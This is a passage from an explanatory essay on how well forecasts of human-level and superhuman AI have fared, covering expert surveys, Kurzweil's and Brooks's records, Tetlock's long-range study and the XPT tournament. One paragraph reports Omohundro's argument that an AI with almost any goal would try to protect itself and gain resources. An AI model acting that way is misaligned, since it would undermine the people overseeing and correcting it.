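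A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 if governments leave AI companies alone, but only a 10% chance if they impose limits like those Altman and Brockman now want. If the forecaster thinks limits are as likely as not, the overall forecast is 35%. Suppose the warning then persuades governments to impose limits, and 2035 passes without superintelligence. That outcome weakly tests the 10% estimate but doesn't test the 60% estimate, which was the forecaster's main claim about the technology. Stating both estimates at the start at least lets readers see which one the outcome tests.

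### Evidence inside companies

Outsiders may not know when a milestone has been reached. OpenAI said that the Navier–Stokes proof it announced in September came from an internal model more capable than Astra, the model it had just released. AGI Society notes that Astra cannot necessarily do what another system can. Anyone who dated AI's progress by public releases would have put it too late, and nobody outside OpenAI could say by how much. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment also hid evidence about why progress was speeding up.

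A delay of a few months between a company having an ability and showing it publicly hardly matters to a forecast for 2047, but it could determine whether a forecast for the end of 2027 is judged correct. Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting when a company will publicly demonstrate an ability, which can be checked, though the company may have had the ability earlier. A forecast that AI will be responsible for most AI progress by some date can't be scored this way, however carefully it is worded, because public demonstrations don't show what caused the progress.

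### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that the difficulty was one of logic. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he claimed to have refuted the idea of scientifically predicting the course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his steps, which come down to this:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
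3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Popper defended the second step by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. He admitted that this was not a strict proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?* quotes a similar argument about concepts from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. He argued that anyone who predicts the invention of a radically new concept has to explain what the concept is, and so has already invented it.

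Superhuman AI depends on research, so the argument applies to it. But the argument rules out much less than its conclusion suggests, because it concerns only the content of a discovery. In 2020, someone could have predicted that an AI would help settle the Riemann hypothesis by 2030 without knowing any of the proof. *Future of Science* mentions research on fusion power, where nobody knows whether fusion will ever be commercially useful, but physicists can judge whether their experiments are good enough to find out. Popper allowed predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, such as those economists make.

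Popper's argument is a bigger problem for forecasters who predict dates. If today's methods and more chips are enough to reach some capability, its date depends mostly on spending and engineering, and the argument hardly matters. If the capability needs an idea that nobody has had, forecasters don't know how many steps remain. They can still go by how often such ideas have come in the past, much as a life insurer can predict how many customers will die without knowing which ones. This approach worked for Moore's law, which held for decades although nobody in 1965 could have described the chipmaking methods that later kept it going. But chipmaking advanced through many small discoveries, and an average is little help in predicting when a single missing breakthrough will come. AI researchers disagree about whether a breakthrough is missing, so forecasters have good reason to spread their forecasts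 over many years, though they can still make them.

The argument is strongest against detailed accounts of what a superintelligence would invent. A forecaster can give odds that it would cure Alzheimer's disease, but can't say how it would do so.

### What old forecasts can teach

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) mainly found that it is difficult to learn much from past long-range forecasts about how far to trust such forecasts. Muehlhauser examined forecasts made at least ten years ahead and commissioned a new study of them, working on behalf of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

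Many predictions were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count, or one that beat people at chess. Another forecast from the same year was that a central data store with "wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. The internet fits that description in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. The true figure was about 370, so the forecast was only about 10 parts per million too high.

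Even precisely worded forecasts were sometimes hard to check. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the study's two sources gave different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but very overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Muehlhauser seldom found a simple method, such as extending the previous trend, to compare the forecasts with, so he couldn't tell whether correct forecasts showed skill or the questions were easy. As far as he could discover, nobody connected with the best-known forecasting exercises ever went back to check the forecasts.

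The old forecasts therefore provide little evidence about whether long-range forecasts are usually wrong. A commenter on *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a discussion of his article, objected to the question because long-range forecasting is obviously possible in some cases and obviously impossible in others. Astronomers can date an eclipse a century ahead but nobody can name the president of the United States in 2060, and forecasting superhuman AI falls somewhere between the two in difficulty.

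### Tetlock's 25-year test

Better evidence came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked forecasters precise questions in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some specialists in the subject and the rest educated generalists. They estimated the probability that, within 5, 10 and 25 years, particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the answers after the last 25-year deadlines passed in 2022.

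The researchers chose changes that were uncommon but not unheard of. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions ended in a change. The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better) over all three periods.

| Questions | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changed borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The specialists did clearly better than the generalists on nuclear weapons, and not just because they gave high probabilities more often. When specialists gave an event a chance above 50%, it failed to happen 23% of the time, against 45% for generalists. The specialists also beat a formula that always gave the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialist knowledge made no significant difference, and accuracy fell with longer deadlines about two and a half times as fast as it did on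 nuclear weapons.

These results count against the claim that nobody can predict anything 25 years ahead. They also show that knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee better forecasts about it, which matters when the forecasters are AI researchers. But the evidence is thin, because the samples were small, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the answer scale had no step between 0 and 10%, so 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues say that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and that the period was calm. Predicting superhuman AI is harder in almost every way than predicting a nuclear test, which is easy to recognise, has precedents, and usually requires years of visible preparation.

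The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists put it at 5% within ten years on average, and the generalists at 13%. No attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened by 2007, they would have scored worse than the generalists (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better). One rare event can therefore reverse a good record built up during quiet years, and superhuman AI would be that kind of event. The two groups' 100-year forecasts, which stay open until 2097, were almost the same, at 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

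Forecasts for different periods can be checked against each other without waiting to see what happens. If the chance of an event is f in each year and the years are independent, the chance over T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A steady 1% a year therefore comes to 63% over a century. A forecaster who starts from 1% a year and gives 1% for the century has forgotten that risk accumulates, while one who gives 100% has added up the yearly chances. In the study, most forecasters who began with a chance of 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. The formula suits AI less well, because few people think the yearly chance of superintelligence is constant, but a forecaster who gives 20% by 2035 and 21% by 2060 should be able to explain why the yearly chance drops so much after 2035.

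### What better questions can change

Vague terms are the easiest problem to reduce, since a forecaster can settle the wording in advance and name someone to judge the outcome. People can also get stronger evidence sooner by asking about a nearer event on which the rival views disagree more. Suppose the view that gave superintelligence a 30% chance by 2030 also gives an 80% chance to some agreed milestone in AI research by the end of 2028, while the sceptical view gives the milestone 30%. If AI misses the milestone, someone who began with 50% on each view would move to 22% on the first and 78% on the sceptical one. A miss on the original question would move them only to 42% and 58%, and two years later. If AI reaches the milestone, they would move to 73% on the first view and 27% on the sceptical one.

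A nearer milestone tests a prediction only as far as it is tied to the predicted event. A sceptic could expect AI to reach every milestone up to 2028 and still think that superintelligence needs a breakthrough nobody has made. Reaching those milestones would not show who is right about superintelligence, because both sides expected it. Tetlock and colleagues found a similar stalemate among people who study forecasting. Neither those who think long-range prediction is hopeless nor those who think it sometimes works had said what result would change their minds. They propose that opponents agree on the bets beforehand.

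However a prediction is worded, the first arrival of superhuman AI can happen only once, and we can't observe what would have happened if nobody had acted on the forecast. People usually look at a forecaster's record on other questions instead, but that helps only if skill at those questions carries over to this one.

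## How accurate were earlier predictions?

Every forecast that put human-level AI in the twentieth century was too early, and some came from the field's founders. Sceptics made large errors in the other direction.

### Dated forecasts from 1950 to 1993

The computing pioneer Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer would convince an average questioner that it was human 30% of the time in five minutes of typed conversation. Apart from disputed results with simple chatbots, no computer did this until the 2020s. In a 1957 talk Herbert Simon, who had helped to write some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Machines could not do this in 1985, and as of December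 2026 no robot can do the work of a plumber or a home nurse.

*Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, but he had written in a 1967 book that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation", or by roughly the mid-1990s.

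In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about ten trillion operations a second. He extended the trend in the price of computing and concluded that a $10 million supercomputer would reach humanlike performance before 2010. By 2010 a supercomputer at that price could do far more than ten trillion operations a second, but no program came close to human intelligence.

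Vinge's 1993 essay predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, and gave 2005 to 2030 as the likely range for its arrival. The first deadline has passed, though someone could argue in hindsight that the chips and methods of 2023 were enough to count as "the means". The second deadline is four years away.

### The database of 95 predictions

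Famous failed predictions may be unrepresentative, since people remember the embarrassing ones. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger set of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected them from the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI.

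Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year by which the forecaster saw a 50% chance of human-level AI if there was one, and the median answer if the source was a survey. If a forecaster gave a date only for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, Armstrong used that date unadjusted.

The predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 forecasters (36%) expected AI to arrive 16 to 25 years after they made their prediction. One explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem relevant, and the researcher's career will probably be over before anyone can call the forecast wrong.

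Repeatedly predicting that AI is about twenty years away can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks human-level AI has the same 3.4% chance of arriving every year should always give a median of twenty years. On that view, the chance of getting from 1956 to 2012 without it was about 14%, which is low but not low enough to rule the view out. This excuses only forecasters who were unsure of the date, and most didn't say how sure they were.

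Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another suspicion, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Their best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to an error in how Armstrong and Sotala had built and read a spreadsheet. The main clue was that their public dataset didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, agreed and explained that a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant had led to a false conclusion in the paper. Experts may still be no better than others at predicting when AI will arrive, but this study is no longer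 evidence for that. The finding that predictions cluster around twenty years still holds, because it doesn't depend on who counts as an expert.

Before Grace reported the error, her research group, AI Impacts, had published a modified version of the dataset and found differences between groups. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, researchers working on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, and people who made public statements gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. The second difference may be because researchers who think AI is a century away seldom say so publicly.

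The dataset's six predictions from before 1980 were probably too early as a group. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares them with a survey from the early 1970s, in which the AI researcher Donald Michie questioned 63 people. Michie's respondents were more pessimistic than the six predictions, and most apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014. So the famous optimists were not representative of their field by the 1970s. The survey is not evidence of what researchers thought in the 1950s.

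### Expert insiders and a philosopher

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged five well-known cases by what people could have known at the time. One was the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers wanted ten people to spend two months trying to get machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these.

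Armstrong and colleagues thought the Dartmouth proposal would have looked like the most reliable forecast available at the time. The organisers had worked with early computers, had solved hard problems by building simple models first, and had broken the task into parts. But they assumed that what people find easy, such as understanding a sentence, would also be easy for a machine. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues wrote that machines had still not completed any of the proposed tasks. That is no longer true for language and for many hard problems. The organisers were right that machines could learn to do these things, but they badly underestimated how long it would take.

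The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in computing when he attacked the field of AI in *Alchemy and AI* (1965). He correctly predicted that early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties, and he explained why ambiguous language would be one of them. But he also suggested that computers might be near the limit of their abilities and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. He was right about the next few decades, which insiders with better credentials got wrong, but he was wrong about what computers can do today.

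Two of the other cases were arguments without dates. John Searle argued that a program could answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language. This sets no limit on what machines can do, so Armstrong and colleagues drew a forecast from the intuition behind it, that a team building AI from brain-like parts should beat a team programming ordinary computers. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge. The most capable AI systems since then have run on ordinary computers, but they use networks loosely inspired by neurons, so both sides could claim to have been right. Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal, even winning at chess, would try to protect itself and gain resources. Armstrong and colleagues accepted this as a strong warning about what could happen, but not as proof that it would.

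### Kurzweil's record

The fifth case was Kurzweil, who has made far more checkable predictions than most forecasters. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 of his own predictions and counted 115 as correct and another 12 as essentially correct, meaning a year or two off. Together these are the 86% that his admirers often quote.

Armstrong organised an independent check of the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He split them into 172 statements, and nine volunteers graded these in random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. The table shows each grade's share of all the volunteers' grades, rounded.

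| Grade | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

For 2009, the volunteers gave 42% of their grades to the true side and 46% to the false side. *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's account of that first round, also reports grades from a second group of volunteers, from the website Youtopia. They were harsher, giving 30% to the true side and 57% to the false side, but their grades are weaker evidence because they didn't grade the statements in random order.

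The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five of the statements about 2019, and they called all five false. Most of these concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye. The statement with the best average grade was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Kurzweil had also predicted that most meetings would take place remotely, which was false in 2019 and became true in 2020 only because of the Covid-19 pandemic. A grader working a year later would have marked that prediction correct because of an event he hadn't foreseen.

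In 2022, the programmer Dan Luu checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and put their accuracy at 7%. The estimates of 7%, 42% and 86% differ partly because the graders used different lists. Much of the remaining difference comes from how they counted.

One choice in grading is whether to split a prediction that makes several claims. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list split this into two statements, and one of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true. A grader who kept the sentence whole would have marked it false. If forecasts have three independent parts, each with a 60% chance of being right, about 60% of the parts will be right but only about 22% of the forecasts will be right in full.

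Graders also differ on partial credit. Luu argues that a prediction is false as written unless it is simply true, and only 3 of the 105 statements about 2019 had an average grade that rounded to "true". *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed the same data after removing volunteers who had skipped many statements. It found 3 true statements by the average grade, 6 by the median and 14 by the most common grade. The same grades can therefore give Kurzweil a score of 3% or 13%, depending on how they are combined.

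None of these choices brings an independent score close to 86%. Armstrong and colleagues still considered a score of 42% for 2009 impressive, because many of the predictions were specific. They were more worried by Kurzweil's high opinion of his own results, which suggested that he wasn't learning from his mistakes. They advised readers to trust his model of steady exponential progress in computing more than his personal judgement.

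IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil began studying technological change because bad timing is a major reason why technology businesses fail. By that standard, being ten years early is a serious error, although his defenders often say that he is right but early. He also keeps moving some of his dates later. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016, according to Luu, he expected this by 2029, 18 years later than he first predicted.

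### Do good hardware forecasts count?

Kurzweil's broad claim that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper held up well, but he was often wrong about the details. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 noted that Kurzweil had expected chips made of carbon nanotubes, and that he generally overestimated changes in hardware and biology. He did better on software, including speech recognition and translation apps, which had become good only in the few years before 2020.

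Even a perfect record of predicting hardware would be little evidence that a forecaster can predict machine intelligence. In 1999 both Kurzweil and a sceptic about AI could expect chips to keep improving, so the improvement doesn't favour either view. They would have disagreed about whether enough computing power would lead to intelligence. Armstrong and Sotala describe this as a difference between "grind", which more money and work will reliably finish, and "insight", which needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Forecasters who argue from Moore's law to AI assume that only grind remains, often without defending that assumption, and Moravec's forecast failed at this step from hardware to intelligence.

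The link between computing and intelligence looks stronger now than it did in 2010. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, the 2010 edition of Shane Legg's yearly review of his own predictions, began with a graph of the fastest computers over fifty years. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind later that year, thought 2025 was the most likely year for roughly human-level AI. That forecast was bold at the time and is close to what some people now say has happened, though Huang and Brockman announced AGI in 2026 without defining it. Legg is also easy to pick out in hindsight. Forecasters who were right about hardware deserve trust about intelligence only if they also correctly predicted what machines could do with a given amount of computing.

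### The sceptics' record

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Soon after that match, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, but AlphaGo did so 19 years later, in 2016.

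Brooks, the roboticist who in 2017 expected to wait well over a century for human-level AI, has kept an unusually careful record of his predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In the others, he predicted either that it would happen by a certain year or that it would not happen in his lifetime, which he takes to mean before 2050.

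Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concluded that his predictions had held up well, though "overall I was a little too optimistic". He had said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He had also predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, based on research already published. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, fit that description, although he admits that he had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the date. He wrongly expected conversational agents with long-term memory to be widely used by 2025, and he says today's chatbots don't meet that standard.

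In mid-2026, Brooks settled seven more predictions ahead of their dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and left 19 open. For example, he had predicted that no robot before 2028 would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He has yet to see a reliable demonstration of even one such task.

Brooks's format makes his predictions more likely to succeed, because an event that happens late can't prove a "no earlier than" forecast wrong. He predicted that people would be on Mars, using supplies sent ahead of them, no earlier than 2032. He now considers that date wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark the prediction as "not wrong". He would give it the same mark if people first reached Mars in 2100.

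Brooks also grades his own predictions, and some of his decisions are debatable. He predicted that no major American city would have driverless taxis with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. The company Waymo already carries passengers in several cities with nobody at the wheel, but Brooks leaves the prediction open because remote staff help the cars when they get into difficulty. Many passengers would say that the event happened years before his earliest date. He did agree to count Waymo's service when judging another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach fifty big American cities before 2028, and he still expects to be right about that one. Readers can regrade him because he publishes the original wording and dates.

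Most of the settled predictions concern physical machines and how fast people adopt them, so they are good evidence for his caution about robots but weaker evidence about machine intelligence, where his boldest claims are still open. He expects no robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050. Nothing on his 2018 list would have led a reader to expect AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2026. But Lean checked that proof, which fits one of his newer predictions, for 2026 to 2035, that people will surround language models with other mechanisms to keep them in check.

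### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists

Two 2022 reviews of futurists' predictions reached nearly opposite conclusions. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he wanted forecasters who had not become famous for being right. He asked the firm Arb Research to grade predictions from their non-fiction, and it searched 475 files, about a third of the total. The table covers predictions about events at least 30 years away and excludes ambiguous results.

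| Writer | All predictions correct | Difficult predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky was impressed that casual guesses so far ahead were right almost half the time, and he expected today's more careful forecasts about AI to do at least as well. But many of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb filled in a typical one. If the ambiguous results count as failures, Asimov's accuracy falls to 35% and Clarke's to 40%.

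Karnofsky also cites *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Later graders judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser had called Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident because he read them as 90% to 95% sure. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks people can still learn from predictions that come true 45% of the time. His view is reasonable if readers lower the stated confidence themselves.

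Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found poor records throughout. He rated Kurzweil's predictions 7% accurate, the physicist Michio Kaku's 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon's 10%, while several others made predictions too vague to score. Luu found that these futurists tended to apply a few big ideas to every subject, without knowing the subjects well or studying their own past errors. The better forecasters he discusses had deep knowledge of their fields. For example, the programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions about the software industry right, though most of the predictions looked only five to ten years ahead.

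Luu chose the better forecasters from memory and admits that this could bias the comparison. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, had won all 23 of his settled bets. Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash claims, so his record shows good judgement about which claims to challenge but is weak evidence that he could foresee a great change. Luu's main list has the opposite bias, since people can become famous as futurists by making dramatic predictions, which usually fail. Neither review shows how an ordinary well-informed person would have done on the same questions, so it is hard to judge whether 45% is a good score or 7% a bad one.

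Choosing which forecasters or predictions to highlight can make almost any record look impressive. If 1,000 people each make ten predictions with an even chance of coming true, about one of them will get all ten right by luck, and journalists will want to interview that person. A forecaster can also accumulate successes by making many predictions. Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right has 20 successes to advertise.

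Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are also hard to judge because, until it arrives, the only ones that can be checked are those whose dates have passed, and all of those are wrong. Armstrong and Sotala compared current predictions with 15 whose dates had passed, and all 15 had failed. They could not have found a success, however good the forecasters were. The same effect makes sceptics look accurate. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, someone who had said "not this year" every year since 1956 will have been right 74 times and wrong once.

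## How well do expert surveys and forecasting tournaments predict AI?

Since 2022, AI researchers and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. Surveys and tournaments are still better evidence than the records of famous futurists, because they record a whole group's views in advance, so nobody can pick out the lucky forecasters afterwards. But the dates they give for human-level AI can shift by decades depending on how the question is worded, and accurate forecasts of next year's test scores are little help in deciding which of those dates to believe.

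### How the surveys of AI researchers work

Müller and Bostrom (2016) found in an early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, that the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has since led a larger series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

For the 2023 survey, her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. To avoid hearing mainly from people with strong opinions, they paid respondents, sent reminders, and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 15% took part, compared with 4% in another recent survey of similar size. A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who answer think differently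 from those who don't. The team found one such difference. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to reply and expected human-level AI sooner, so the survey might have given a slightly earlier date if more people had taken part.

In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then average everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%.

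Expert surveys average researchers' probabilities rather than their estimates in years, because a few very large answers would dominate an average of years. In 2023, the median answer for how long before machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years. Averaging probabilities can produce a forecast that no researcher holds. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%.

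| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 (738 respondents) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 (2,778 respondents) | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' forecast for when AI could do every task hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were little more than a year apart. ChatGPT launched in that period. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six conferences and journals in the 2023 survey, but respondents from the other four gave similar answers, so the wider pool doesn't explain the change. The forecasts for particular tasks don't explain it either. Both surveys asked about 32 of the same tasks, such as folding laundry, and the average date for these moved only one year earlier.

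### How wording changes the answer

The table's two dates for 2023 are 69 years apart, but they should be close together. In both questions, machines must work without help and do the job better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of people is very unlikely to explain the gap.

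Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differed. They note that before answering the occupations question, people had to estimate dates for four particular jobs, including surgeon, and then think of one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Picturing a difficult job may have made full automation seem further away. People who got the tasks question were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

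Another possible cause is that people read "full automation of labor" as a forecast about real workplaces, despite the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, shows that even specialists make this mistake, since it describes the 2116 figure as requiring economic deployment.

The surveys also varied how they asked for dates. Half of the respondents received a probability and supplied a number of years, while the other half received a number of years and supplied a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw answers from 2023:

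| Milestone | Median answer when asked for the years until a 50% chance | Median answer when asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 50% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

For every task, changing the form of the question doubled the predicted wait. People with firm views about the date would have given about the same answer either way, so many respondents were probably forming their opinions as they answered.

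Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations, and used the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the mean. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He isn't confident that the median is the better choice, but his result shows how much the headline date depends on the analysis. Journalists and researchers have quoted the 2047 date far more often than the one for occupations. The experts also disagree widely, which the 2047 date alone doesn't show. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

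The survey also asked what would happen after machines could do every task. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people in all professions within two years, and 60% within thirty. A straight line between those answers reaches 50% about 24 years after human-level AI. Unlike Good, most of these researchers did not expect superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI. But the median respondent gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct when asked about it directly.

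### The forecast for a famous mathematics problem

In December 2024 the same series asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the median answer as about 2054. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. AI produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that month and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis two months later, so the median was about 28 years too late.

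A median date still leaves some chance of early success. If the yearly chance were constant and the cumulative chance reached 50% after thirty years, the chance of success within the first two years would be 4.5%. The result therefore counts heavily against the typical researcher's view, but doesn't prove it was unreasonable. The result would favor a forecast of a 45% chance by the end of 2026 over that view by a factor of ten.

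Others did only a little better. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. The 339 experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, which is about 9% by the end of 2026 at a constant yearly rate. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

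### The 2022 tournament

Unlike surveys, which pay people the same whether they are right or wrong, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tried to reward accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve forecasts, ran it over four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other possible threats to humanity. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts as they argued with teammates, and could win prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better.

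Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, the long-range questions used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages careful thought, since careful people should reach similar answers. But if the whole group shares a mistake, anyone who avoids it scores worse than those who make it.

The tournament asked when the public would first know of a single AI system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn a particular Atari game quickly. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median expert said 2046. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. AI experts gave 9%, though only five of them answered.

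A survey after the tournament showed that people held some of these views loosely. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. For experts in all fields, the medians were 16% and 10%. Logically, the probability for 2100 can't be lower, because the longer period includes the shorter one. The same number of people in each group answered both questions, so the medians would have been consistent if every respondent had been.

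By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
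| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
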